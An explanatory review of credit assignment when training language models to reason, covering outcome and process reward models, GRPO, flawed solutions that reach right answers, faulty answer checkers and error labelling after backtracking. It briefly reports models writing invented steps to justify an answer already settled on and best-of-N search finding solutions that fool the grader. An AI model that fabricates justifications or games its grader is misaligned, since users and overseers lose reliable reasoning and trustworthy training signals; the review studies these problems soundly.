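# When step-level graders and final answers disagree: credit assignment errors in training models to reason

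## What do step graders and outcome graders measure?

Large language models solve mathematics problems by writing out their working, and developers improve the models by grading what they write. An outcome grader grades the final answer, which a program can compare with an answer key. A step grader grades each step, which is harder to check. Their grades sometimes conflict, because a solution can contain a bad step and still reach the right answer, or go wrong after several sound steps. Training on these grades may then encourage a bad step or discourage a good one. Most research on this problem uses mathematics because the answers are easy to check, so some of the findings may not carry over to fields without an answer key.

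### How a solution gets its grade

A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. Asked to simplify the fraction 16/64, a model might write "divide top and bottom by 16", start a new line, write "16/64 = 1/4" and stop. Researchers usually treat each line or short paragraph as one step, partly for convenience. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their model to put every step on its own line so that a program could tell where each one ended. A prefix is the problem plus all the steps up to a given point. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, the model is called a "policy". In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) describe the policy as a mapping from the problem and the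 steps so far to a next step.

During training, a program can mark answers against an answer key. New problems have no key, so developers train a second model to grade solutions. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem in a set of grade-school word problems, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a "verifier" to predict the mark. A model trained on final-answer correctness to score solutions, which Uesato and colleagues called an outcome-supervised reward model, is now usually called an outcome reward model (ORM).

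Lightman and colleagues compare the outcome reward model (ORM) with a process-supervised reward model, now called a process reward model (PRM), which learns from labels on the steps. They paid people to mark each step as positive, negative or neutral. After each step, the trained PRM outputs the probability that the step is correct, and the product of these probabilities is the score of the whole solution. A single doubtful step therefore lowers the score even if the other steps are good. An ORM can't learn from step labels, and its training label is the same for a solution with perfect working and one that reached the answer by luck. Cobbe and colleagues noted in 2021 that some solutions reach the correct answer by flawed reasoning and enter the training data as false positives.

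One of the two main uses of graders is best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N solutions to a problem and a program keeps the one the grader scores highest. Cobbe and colleagues mostly used N = 100, but accuracy rose until about 400 candidates and then began to fall. They attributed the fall to the search finding solutions that fool the grader.

The other use is reinforcement learning, where the score serves as a reward and training makes high-scoring text more likely. When the final answer is checkable, developers can drop the learned grader and reward the check itself. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models, introduced the name for this: reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. For a problem x and a written solution y, the reward is

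v(x, y) = α if the final answer is correct, and 0 otherwise.

The Tulu team set α to 10 and subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The value of v does not depend on the working. For mathematics problems, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference.

A grading mistake does more harm in training than in selection, because only training changes the model. If best-of-N selection picks a solution with a bad step, the user gets one badly argued answer. If reinforcement learning rewards the same solution, the model becomes more likely to write that step again, including on problems where it leads to the wrong answer.

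### Credit assignment

When a reward arrives only at the end, it is unclear which earlier choices earned it. This is the credit assignment problem, and it is much older than language models. A chess program that learns only from wins and losses has it too. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. Part of the difficulty, according to the survey, is distinguishing lucky outcomes from those caused by good decisions. For a written solution, credit assignment means deciding which steps deserve reward or blame for the final result.

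An outcome grader gives a single right-or-wrong mark to a whole solution, which can be very long. Zhang (2026) reports in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens per solution on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), deals with this by not trying to tell the tokens apart. As *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets it out, the model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and each solution i receives a reward r_i. The algorithm then computes an "advantage",

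A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean reward in the group and σ the standard deviation (a tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero). A positive advantage makes the text of that solution more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. Every token in the solution gets the same A_i. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter solutions. It has an obvious cost, which *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) names "positive-credit contamination": unreliable tokens inside a right-answer solution collect the same positive credit as the sound ones.

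An older method, PPO, is more fine-grained. It trains a second model to predict the reward from each point in the text, which gives every token its own baseline. Zhang notes that researchers still dispute how good those baselines are for language models.

### Validity and value

To say that a step received the wrong credit, one needs a standard for the right credit, and the literature has two.

The first is validity. A step is valid if it is true and follows from the problem and the earlier steps. Equivalently, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what precedes it. For example, 16/64 = 1/4 is true, but a solution that derives it by crossing out the two sixes contains an error, because the result does not follow from that operation. A step's validity does not depend on what happens later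 in the solution.

The second is value, the probability that a given model, continuing from a prefix, reaches the correct final answer:

V(prefix) = P(correct answer | prefix, model).

This is a special case of a standard idea, the value of a state, which Pignatelli and colleagues define as the expected total reward a policy collects from that state onwards. If the only reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no discount for delay, this value is the probability of a right answer.

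The value of a prefix depends on which model continues from it, but the validity of a step does not. Suppose a prefix halves both numbers in 16/64 to get 8/32, and a reliable model goes on to reach 1/4 in 98 of 100 attempts, while a less reliable one does so in 60 (the figures are invented). The value of the prefix is 0.98 for the first model and 0.60 for the second. The step is valid in both cases, and would be even if no model could finish the problem. The value of a prefix with an invalid step also varies by model. Suppose the prefix instead subtracts 16 from the top and bottom to get 0/48. A model that simply continues will answer 0, so the value is close to zero. A model that tends to recheck its work might start again and have a good chance of success, although the subtraction is still invalid.

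Validity and value also require different evidence. A person who knows arithmetic can judge validity by reading the prefix. Reading isn't enough to determine value, so researchers usually estimate it by having a model finish the solution several times and counting the right answers.

The literature uses "process reward model" (PRM) for graders of both quantities. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for models that evaluate whether the current step is correct, and calls a model that predicts future success a value model. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) also defines a PRM by step correctness, and warns in a footnote that other papers use the term for something that behaves like a value function. One such paper, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*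 (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, defines the quality of a step as the probability of a correct final answer given the problem and the steps so far, which is V in different notation.

The term "ORM" is almost as ambiguous as "PRM". Uesato and colleagues' ORM gives a score after every step, and they point out that a policy that maximizes this score picks the steps with the highest estimated chance of leading to the correct answer. Cobbe and colleagues likewise say that their verifier, which makes a prediction after every token, can be viewed as a value function. Li and colleagues' PRM is therefore closer in meaning to an ORM applied partway through a solution than to the PRM that Lightman and colleagues trained on human labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still separates ORMs, which learn from a fixed set of labelled solutions, from value functions,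 which train alongside the policy on its current output. Readers of these papers need to check how the step labels were made, because the name "PRM" alone doesn't establish what the score means.

### Four ways to simplify 16/64

A solution's steps can be valid or flawed and its answer can be right or wrong, which makes four combinations. Suppose a model samples one solution of each kind to "simplify 16/64" and receives a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so GRPO gives the solutions with right answers an advantage of +1 and those with wrong answers −1.

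| Solution | First step | Final answer | Credit the first step receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide top and bottom by 16 to get 1/4 | Valid | Right | +1 |
| Cancel the sixes to get 1/4 | Flawed | Right | +1 |
| Halve both numbers to get 8/32, halve again with a slip to get 4/18, then reduce to 2/9 | Valid | Wrong | −1 |
| Subtract 16 from top and bottom to get 0/48, which is 0 | Flawed | Wrong | −1 |

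The division and the subtraction cause no trouble, since credit and validity agree.

Cancelling the sixes is a flawed success, meaning a correct final answer reached through at least one invalid step. People can miss the error too. *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (Ekhad, 2017) retells a story from the game theorist Haim Shapira, who "simplified" 64/16 in front of his students by striking out the sixes, and nobody objected for a minute.

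Rewarding the correct answer to 16/64 strengthens the trick of cancelling matching digits, even though the trick rarely works. For 16/62 it gives 1/2, but the correct simplification is 8/31, or about 0.26. MathWorld's *Anomalous Cancellation* lists only four proper fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators for which it works: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. In each, the last digit of the numerator matches the first digit of the denominator. There are 360 two-digit proper fractions with this pattern and no zeros, and the trick fails on 356 of them.

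Training on plenty of other fractions would soon discourage this trick, because it would give wrong answers far more often than right ones. Shortcuts that work on most of the training problems are more worrying, since checking answers won't discourage them until the model meets a different kind of problem. They are also hard to find, because anyone with an answer key can filter out bad reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, but not bad reasoning that ends in a right one. Uesato and colleagues therefore reported errors in the working separately from errors in the answer.

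If every step in a solution is valid, the final answer can be marked wrong only if the key is mistaken or the question is ambiguous. The conflict in the halving solution therefore concerns a single step. The second halving was wrong (half of 32 is 16, not 18), but the first was correct and was penalized too. The last line correctly reduces 4/18 to 2/9, but 4/18 is already wrong. Gadetsky and colleagues observe that what it means for a step to be correct can become ambiguous after an error, and most labelling schemes stop at the first error, the earliest invalid step in a solution.

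If steps are judged by value, finer credit assignment would help with only one of these two conflicts. Suppose the careless model, starting from the beginning, simplifies 16/64 correctly 55% of the time. Halving raises its chance of success to 60%, and the slip lowers it to almost zero. A grader that tracked these changes would correctly credit the halving and blame the slip. But cancelling the sixes raises the chance from 55% to nearly 100%, because the model then only has to report 1/4. The same grader would give this invalid step more credit than the halving, and that would be correct as a prediction about this problem.

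If steps are judged by their validity, a training signal can make two kinds of credit error. It can reward an invalid step, as the answer check does with the cancelled sixes, which strengthens a rule that wrongly turns 16/62 into 1/2. It can also punish a valid step, as it does with the first halving, which discourages a method that works on every fraction with an even numerator and denominator.

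## How do flawed steps reach right answers?

Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, by a coincidence of digits. Most right answers with flawed steps have more ordinary causes, and some of the flaws are so minor that readers disagree about whether to count them. Partly for this reason, studies of strong models since 2025 have found flaws in anywhere from roughly a tenth to all of the right answers, depending on the models, the problems and the grader's rules.

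### Errors that do no damage

A flawed solution can reach the right answer when two errors cancel. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of model-written solutions in which experts marked the earliest error, includes a solution that came close to doing this. The problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The model correctly subtracted a full turn to get cos 208°, then used a false rule, cos θ = cos(180° − θ), to turn this into cos 28°. The true rule has a minus sign, and the model's final answer was wrong. If the model had applied the false rule again, to 28°, it would have reached the correct answer, 152, because each use gets the sign wrong and the two errors cancel. The working would still be invalid, since the rule is false.

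A solution with a single error can also reach the right answer if the answer doesn't depend on that error. If 130 pupils need buses with 40 seats each, the division gives 3.25, but a model that writes 3.4 still rounds up to 4 buses. The step is invalid because the figure is false, though many teachers would deduct at most one mark. A false remark that the solution never uses, such as that 130 is divisible by 4, matters even less.

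When a question asks for a count, a false step can leave the answer right in the same way. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, looked for false steps in three frontier models' answers to hard physics questions. One question was how many eigenvalues (characteristic numbers of a physical system) lie below 14. The model's solution stated that every nonzero eigenvalue occurs exactly twice, and counted three (zero and one pair). The supposed pair is two different numbers, about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right. This is more serious than the bus example because the model used the false claim to justify its count.

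Uesato and colleagues give an example in which a seemingly fatal false statement doesn't change the answer. A man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every 2 days? The model correctly multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day. It then writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2 and answers 12. A correct solution does the same two multiplications, but it does the second because the question covers two days.

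The step is invalid, because there are not 2 days in a day. The model may have had the right idea and worded it badly, which would fit the arithmetic. If so, the mistake would keep giving right answers, unlike cancelling digits. If the question covered 5 days and the model wrote "there are 5 days in a day", it would multiply by 5 and be right again, so an answer check would never catch the habit. Uesato and colleagues had trained this model on final answers alone, and they point out that under such training the steps need not make sense in ordinary English. They also call the example "lemon-picked", meaning that they chose it for being bad, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

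Sometimes the model corrects its own error. Asked for 15% of 80, it might write that the answer is 15, then write that 10% is 8 and 5% is 4, so the answer must be 12. The first claim is false and therefore invalid, but the final argument doesn't use it, and some readers would give the model credit for checking. Yeadon and colleagues don't count it as an error if a model tries an approach and drops it, but they do count a false claim, even if the model later corrects it. How to treat such exploration was the largest source of disagreement when they piloted their rules. A scheme that stops at the first error would mark the solution wrong at "15", before reaching the correction.

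### Answers that come before the reasons

A model can also find the answer by guessing, by memory or by spotting a pattern, and then write a justification that doesn't support it. Suppose a problem asks for the largest C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b. A model tries a = b = 1, which allows C to be at most 2, then a = 1 and b = 4, which allows 2.5, and concludes that C = 2 "by symmetry". The answer is right, but two trials can't rule out other values of a and b that would force C lower, and symmetry alone doesn't show that (a + b)/√(ab) is smallest when a = b. The model could have proved the bound by noting that (√a − √b)² is never negative and expanding it to get a + b ≥ 2√(ab).

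*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than 5,000 model-written proofs with human grades, describes a flawed solution by xAI's Grok 3 Mini to a geometry problem about points that lie on a circle. The model looked at an equilateral triangle, tried coordinates for one other triangle, and attributed the mismatches to rounding. It then appealed to symmetry for all the remaining triangles. In over 15 solutions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same 2004 geometry problem where it seemed stuck, often when the solution had nothing to do with geometry.

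A model can also reach the right answer by recalling a fact when the task is to reason from a text. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for that kind of task, includes solutions in which the model used a memorized fact instead of the text and was right because the fact matched the answer key.

Models will invent a step to reach an answer they already have. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers gave models a wrong answer and asked for reasoning that would lead to it, to imitate students' errors. In one case the model correctly calculated 18, then changed the calculation without justification to get 36, the answer it had been given. A model that has already settled on the right answer, without saying so, could invent steps in the same way and produce a correct answer with flawed reasoning. It is hard to tell from the text whether this happened in a given solution,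 but a reader can judge the step without knowing, because a step that doesn't follow is invalid wherever the answer came from.

Flawed reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer by luck when there are few possible answers. Part of another question from Yeadon and colleagues asked whether a resonance frequency rises or falls when a player fits a mute to the bridge of a violin, so a random guess had an even chance of being right. The model discussed an amplitude instead, argued that it falls, and answered "down". That answer was correct because the mute adds mass, which lowers the frequency.

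### Missing cases and missing proofs

Suppose the task is to add up all the solutions of x² = 3x. A model divides both sides by x, gets x = 3 and answers 3. Dividing by x is only valid if x is not zero, so this step misses the solution x = 0. But adding zero doesn't change the sum, so the answer is still right. If the question had asked how many solutions there are, the same working would have given 1 instead of 2.

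The division is strictly invalid, but a lenient grader might accept it. Dekoninck and colleagues instructed their judges to accept a proof that would earn at least 5 points out of 7. The examples of errors that lose one point include a small computational mistake and a missed edge case that is easy to settle.

An omitted justification is harder to classify, because a gap is not a false statement. If a solution asserts something true and leaves out the proof, the claim may well follow from the earlier steps, but the reader can't tell whether the model knew why. Studies draw the line in different places:

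- Yeadon and colleagues don't mark a plausible claim as false merely because its proof is missing.
- Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error if it affects the validity of the solution.
- Dekoninck and colleagues accept a skipped step that needs little reasoning. They fail a proof that calls a step trivial when it isn't, or that leaves out heavy algebra.
- Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, give no credit for a claim without sufficient support, and they also fail every later step that builds on a mistake.

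The same solution could therefore count as sound in one dataset and as a flawed success in another. Nobody seriously disputes that a false rule or a generalization from two examples is invalid reasoning. Corrected slips and missing proofs are more open to dispute, and both are common in what models write.

### The ProcessBench rates

The most direct evidence on how frequency changes with difficulty comes from ProcessBench. Zheng and colleagues took problems from four public test sets and had 12 open models solve them. All were Qwen and Llama models of the 2024 generation, and the smallest had 1.5 billion parameters and the largest 72 billion. The researchers then sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, and experts looked for the earliest error in each. These are the results for the solutions with right answers:

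| Problem set | Level | Right-answer solutions | With at least one error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

Sampling equal numbers of right and wrong answers doesn't distort these shares, because each is calculated from right answers alone. The mix of models is a bigger concern. Zheng and colleagues balanced the sample to avoid relying too heavily on the weakest or strongest solvers, whereas in an ordinary sample the strongest would supply most of the right answers. They also discarded about 30% of the solutions because the experts could not agree on them, and they warn that these may include especially hard problems. The 51.8% is best read as a figure for this mixture of models, not for any one of them.

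The rise with difficulty is more robust, because it appeared for every solver. Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. Let p be the chance that a solution is valid throughout, and q the chance that a flawed solution reaches the right answer anyway. If valid solutions always end correctly, the share of right answers with a flaw is

(1 − p)q / (p + (1 − p)q).

Suppose q is 0.1 on both easy and hard problems (an invented figure). If 90% of solutions to the easy problems are valid, about 1% of the right answers come from flawed solutions. If only 10% of solutions to the hard problems are valid, the share is 47%. A flawed solution is equally likely to reach the right answer in both cases, but the hard problems have far fewer valid solutions.

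Other factors probably add to the effect. Solutions to harder problems are longer, which leaves more room for mistakes. Flawed solutions averaged 5.3 steps on GSM8K and almost 9 on the two Olympiad sets. Olympiad problems also tend to have answers that are much easier to guess than to prove, as with the constant C above, and ProcessBench's definition of an error includes missing justifications.

### What newer models do

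The solvers in ProcessBench are now old, and most later studies have held the working to a stricter standard. In early 2025, Mahdavi and colleagues examined model solutions to 455 problems from the shortlists of the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which reports their results, when OpenAI's o1 gave the right final answer, its solution was fully correct only 12.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for o3-mini and zero for DeepSeek-R1.

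*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports gaps of a similar size. Its benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 new Olympiad-level test problems about inequalities, rewritten so that each has an answer a program can check, either the best possible constant or the correct relation sign. One model judge checks the answer, and four others check for generalization from examples, logical gaps, unjustified approximations and miscalculations. A solution is sound only if it passes all five judges. The last column below follows from the other two.

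| Model | Right answer | Right answer and sound steps | Flawed share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 76% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 87% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0% | 6.0% | 14% |

Answer accuracy is a poor measure of soundness here. Grok 3 mini got almost twice as many right answers as o3 but wrote fewer than a third as many sound solutions. A limit of 10,000 tokens per solution probably contributed to the low scores for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, since both wrote sound solutions more often when Sheng and colleagues raised the limit. Gemini's 14% is based on only 14 right answers.

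IneqMath mostly measures whether models prove what they assert, so these numbers are not the share of solutions that contain a falsehood. Across all 29 models, 85.0% of solutions failed the check for logical gaps and 59.7% generalized from examples, but only 6.8% failed the check for miscalculation. Many of the gaps would be acceptable under Yeadon and colleagues' rules. The judges agreed well with human graders overall, but the one that checks calculations was only 71% accurate on the development set.

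Human graders with more lenient rules found smaller gaps. Dekoninck and colleagues had former Olympiad contestants grade proofs for 112 problems from MathArena, a benchmark of 2025 competition problems with final answers. The contestants graded only solutions that ended in the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were about equally good at finding the answer, but when the proof also had to be correct, Gemini lost only about 8% of its accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%. Of o3's answers, 59.5% came with a correct proof. Flawed proofs were again more common on harder problems.

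The physics study by Yeadon and colleagues covers the newest models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each attempted 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert-written questions. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had the right answer, and 24 of those (16%) contained a false step. All but two of the 24, the ones about the eigenvalues and the violin, still had a valid argument for their answer. Among the other 22, eight errors were in an abandoned line of thought or were corrected by the model, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic mistakes that the answer didn't depend on. These counts are somewhat uncertain, since the lead author had to settle the label in 16 of the 24 cases.

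Of the 107 physics solutions that contained a false step, 22% still reached the right answer. *GRACE* reports a corresponding figure of 49.5% for reasoning from texts, although there a flawed step means one that is unfaithful to the text. Uesato and colleagues expected something like this, arguing that a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer but that this may be less true in other fields.

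Research-level mathematics still shows a wide gap between correct answers and complete proofs. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark since updated with 2026 models, pairs proof problems with follow-up questions that have checkable answers. GPT-5.4 scored 75% on the follow-ups but gave complete proofs for only 49% of the problems. The difference doesn't measure how often flawed proofs reach right answers, because the two figures cover different sets of questions and a follow-up may require only a few particular values. One problem, for instance, requires a general formula for the number of certain graphs, but its follow-ups require only the number in three specific cases, which a model could compute without finding the formula. Graders noted that a failed proof often contained just one bad claim, which the model stated confidently and sometimes called a "well-known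 result". Different models occasionally took the same shortcut, so agreement between them didn't show that a step was valid.

Pandit and colleagues had experts grade 1,860 steps that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent Olympiad problems, and 58% passed. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were correct throughout. But most of these problems require a proof and have no short final answer, so these figures can't be compared with answer accuracy.

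The gap has probably narrowed for the best models, but the evidence is indirect, because none of these studies graded the models of 2024 and 2026 on the same problems by the same rules. The drop from 87% for o1 to 43% for o3 on IneqMath is encouraging, as the problems and judges were the same. But o4-mini came out alongside o3 and did far worse, so newer models are not reliably sounder. The 16% in physics is lower still, but the grading there allowed missing proofs. The arithmetic above also suggests that improvement would shift flawed successes towards harder problems before eliminating them. As a model learns to solve a given set of problems properly, its sound solutions to them outnumber the lucky ones, but it still produces both on problems at the limit of its ability.

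## How do correct-looking steps end in wrong answers?

In the example of halving 16/64, one slip led outcome-only training to penalize a valid step along with the mistake. Other solutions fail because of a misreading or a missing case, and some fail only because the answer key is wrong. A step grader could in principle tell these situations apart, but it would have to detect the error, and developers would need a rule for marking the steps that follow it.

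### Where the blame belongs

In the simplest case, the early steps are correct and a later one contains an error. Jia and colleagues show a model's solution to the problem of counting the ways to seat 6 German, 5 French and 3 Italian delegates in a row with each country's delegates together. The first step correctly finds 3! = 6 orders for the countries, and the second correctly finds 720, 120 and 6 orders for the delegates within them. The third step sets up the right product, 6 × 720 × 120 × 6, but evaluates it as 3,104,400 instead of 3,110,400, and the fourth reports that number. The only error is in the multiplication, but an outcome-only signal also penalizes the first two steps, which contain all the combinatorics. With enough samples, much of this penalty cancels out, because the same two steps also receive positive credit in solutions that multiply correctly. This takes longer on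 hard problems, where correct answers are rare.

The fourth step of that solution is wrong only because the third is. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a model that calculates x = 2 when x should be 3. Suppose its next line is 2x + 1 = 5. The substitution is correct, although the true value of 2x + 1 is 7. The error is in the step that produced x = 2, but an outcome-only signal also penalizes the substitution, even though the model needs to substitute correctly.

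Other errors involve no false calculation. In a second example from Jia and colleagues, the task is to find the smallest possible sum of a set of distinct positive integers whose product is 84. The model factorizes 84 as 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 and adds the factors to get 14. The arithmetic is right, but the factors are not distinct because 2 appears twice. The answer is correct only by luck, since 3, 4 and 7 also multiply to 84 and add up to 14. If the product were 36, the same mistake would give 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 10, whereas the best distinct set, 2, 3 and 6, adds up to 11. An outcome-only signal would then penalize the correct factorization along with the step that ignored the distinctness condition.

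Missing cases cause a similar problem. Dividing x² = 3x by x loses the root x = 0, and a grader can point to that step, but some omissions are harder to see. If a solution works through the positive values of a variable and never mentions the negative ones, every line about the positive values may be true. The error is then in the later step that assumes all cases have been covered.

### When the marking is wrong

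A solution can also be valid throughout and still receive no reward, because the answer key is wrong or the program that compares the answers doesn't recognize a match. An outcome-only signal then penalizes every step, even though none is wrong.

Wrong answer keys seem to be the smaller problem. When Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench, they discarded solutions in which the experts found no error but the final answer differed from the reference answer. These were rare (less than 1%) and mostly on Olympiad problems, and some may have contained errors that the experts missed.

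Matching programs fail much more often. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a small reasoning model write four solutions to each of more than 250,000 problems. A widely used rule-based checker rejected about 226,000 of the answers. Two language models re-examined the rejected answers and agreed that 38.5% were correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and disagreed with only one. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in one of the two answers being compared, followed by differences in formatting and notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) also identifies differences in units as a cause.

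The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, not of correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers in mathematics reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. At least 99% of the answers they accept are right. On general science questions they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers, which is one reason to be careful about applying results from mathematics to other subjects. Error rates also depend on a checker's settings. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. Replacing the rules with a language model can make checking less accurate. On 500 competition problems, one such checker rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

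In GRPO, one false rejection can produce a large penalty. Suppose a model writes four valid solutions and the checker rejects one because of its format. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The rejected solution gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58 each. With an accurate checker, all four advantages would be zero. If the checker rejects the only correct solution in a group, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Xu and colleagues found that this was common early in training. The rule-based checker found no correct solution for 50% of the problems, while the language-model check found none for only 35%.

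Training can tolerate many grading errors if they are random. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still scored 72.0% on those 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% without the flips. Another model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped. Rejections that depend on format are not random. A model can avoid them by changing how it writes its answers, so some of the penalties that appear to correct its reasoning actually train it to change its presentation.

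### Steps after the first error

Under the definition of validity, a step must be true and must follow from what came before. Once an earlier step is false, a later step can meet one requirement without meeting the other. If a model has wrongly found x = 2 instead of 3, then 2x + 1 = 5 follows from its work but is false, while x + 4 = 7 is true but doesn't follow. The line x² − 5x + 6 = 0 meets both requirements because it holds for both 2 and 3. A grader who applied the definition literally would pass this line and fail 2x + 1 = 5, even though the model substituted 2 correctly in both.

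Jia and colleagues avoid the problem by labelling prefixes instead of isolated steps. The label y is 1 if the prefix contains an error anywhere and 0 if it doesn't. Adding steps can't remove an error that is already there, so

y(first t + 1 steps) ≥ y(first t steps).

The labels for the seating solution are 0, 0, 1, 1. The fourth label is 1 whether or not the fourth step is valid in isolation, because the prefix ending there includes the error in the third step. The grader that Jia and colleagues trained gave the four prefixes error probabilities of 0.14, 0.07, 0.99 and 0.99.

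These labels record only where the first error is. A solution with one slip followed by perfect reasoning gets the same labels as one with the same slip followed by a dozen more. Even a separate calculation that doesn't use the false result gets a 1 if it comes later. Schemes that stop labelling at the first error discard the later steps, so their graders are never trained on good reasoning after a mistake. This can discard much of a solution, because first errors tend to come early. In ProcessBench, many first errors in the grade-school and MATH solutions fall within the first four steps.

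A grader that labels prefixes but learns only from final answers can also learn to predict the outcome without locating the error, because the last prefix is the whole solution and its label is enough. Jia and colleagues had a grader estimate an error probability for every prefix, took the highest estimate as its verdict on the solution, and trained that verdict to match the final-answer mark. On failed solutions, the estimates stayed near zero until the last step and then jumped, so the grader was in effect an ORM that placed every error at the last step. Their final method uses a weighted average instead of the highest estimate, which gives every prefix some influence on the verdict.

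### Reasoning that backtracks

The rule that an error never goes away doesn't fit reasoning models well, because they often correct their own mistakes. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) includes an 11-step solution to a question about which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. In step 5 the model divides Briana's distance of 4 by her time of 2.5 and gets 0.625 instead of 1.6. It ranks Carla second in step 6 and repeats the ranking in step 7. In step 8 it checks the division but calculates 2.5 / 4 instead of 4 / 2.5. In step 9 it corrects the speed, on the grounds that 4 / 2.5 can't be less than 1, and puts Briana second, which is right. The last two steps confirm this.

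An outcome-only signal rewards all 11 steps, including the faulty recheck. Under the first-error convention, every step from step 5 onwards, including the correction, either counts as wrong or is missing from the data. If the model had stopped at step 8, the outcome signal would have penalized the first four steps, which were sound.

Yang and colleagues replace the convention with two rules:

- **Error propagation:** a step that builds on an earlier error, without correcting it or starting a new approach, is wrong.
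- **Error cessation:** a step that corrects the error, or starts a new approach that is free of errors, is right.

The labels for the running problem are therefore 1 for steps 1 to 4, 0 for steps 5 to 8, and 1 for steps 9 to 11. The rules still give each step a single label, so step 6 gets a 0 because of its ranking, even though it also works out three other runners' speeds without any serious mistake.

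Human checkers agreed with 96.3% of the labels OpenAI's o1 assigned under the rules, compared with 66.8% of GPT-4o's. The instructions also included the correct answer and required o1 to mark the last step by whether the answer matched. This makes the last mark an outcome label, so a solution that reaches the right answer through an uncorrected error still gets a 1 for its last step.

To test whether existing graders could handle self-correction, Yang and colleagues collected two sets of solutions with right answers, one with no errors and one with errors that the model later corrected. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an open PRM, accepted 98% of the first set and 88% of the second. Skywork's PRM dropped from 93% to 59%, and Math-Shepherd's from 79% to 27%. Some of this drop comes from a difference in definitions, since a grader that learned the first-error convention is supposed to reject any solution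 with an error in it. But a developer who used such a grader to pick solutions would discard right answers that the model reached by correcting its own errors.

Yang and colleagues' PRM scored 0.828 on F1, which combines the share of valid steps a grader passes with the share of passed steps that are valid. The best alternative scored 0.768. The comparison somewhat favours their PRM, because o1 helped to label the test steps too. A more informative experiment trained graders on the same solutions with and without the labels after the first error. In best-of-64 selection on MATH problems, the grader trained on full labels reached 79.2% and the one trained on truncated labels reached 78.0%. With enough extra solutions to equalize the number of labels, the second grader also reached 79.2%. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the grader with full labels still did better, but only by two problems.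 Most of the benefit on MATH therefore seems to come from getting more labels out of each solution.

Jia and colleagues suggest another approach, which they haven't tested on backtracking solutions. A program would track which claims depend on which, delete those the model has withdrawn, and have the grader judge only what remains. In the running problem, the program would delete the false speed at step 9 and the estimated error probability should fall, which would identify step 9 as an improvement. This approach keeps the convenient logic of prefix labels, but it requires working out which claims the model has actually abandoned.

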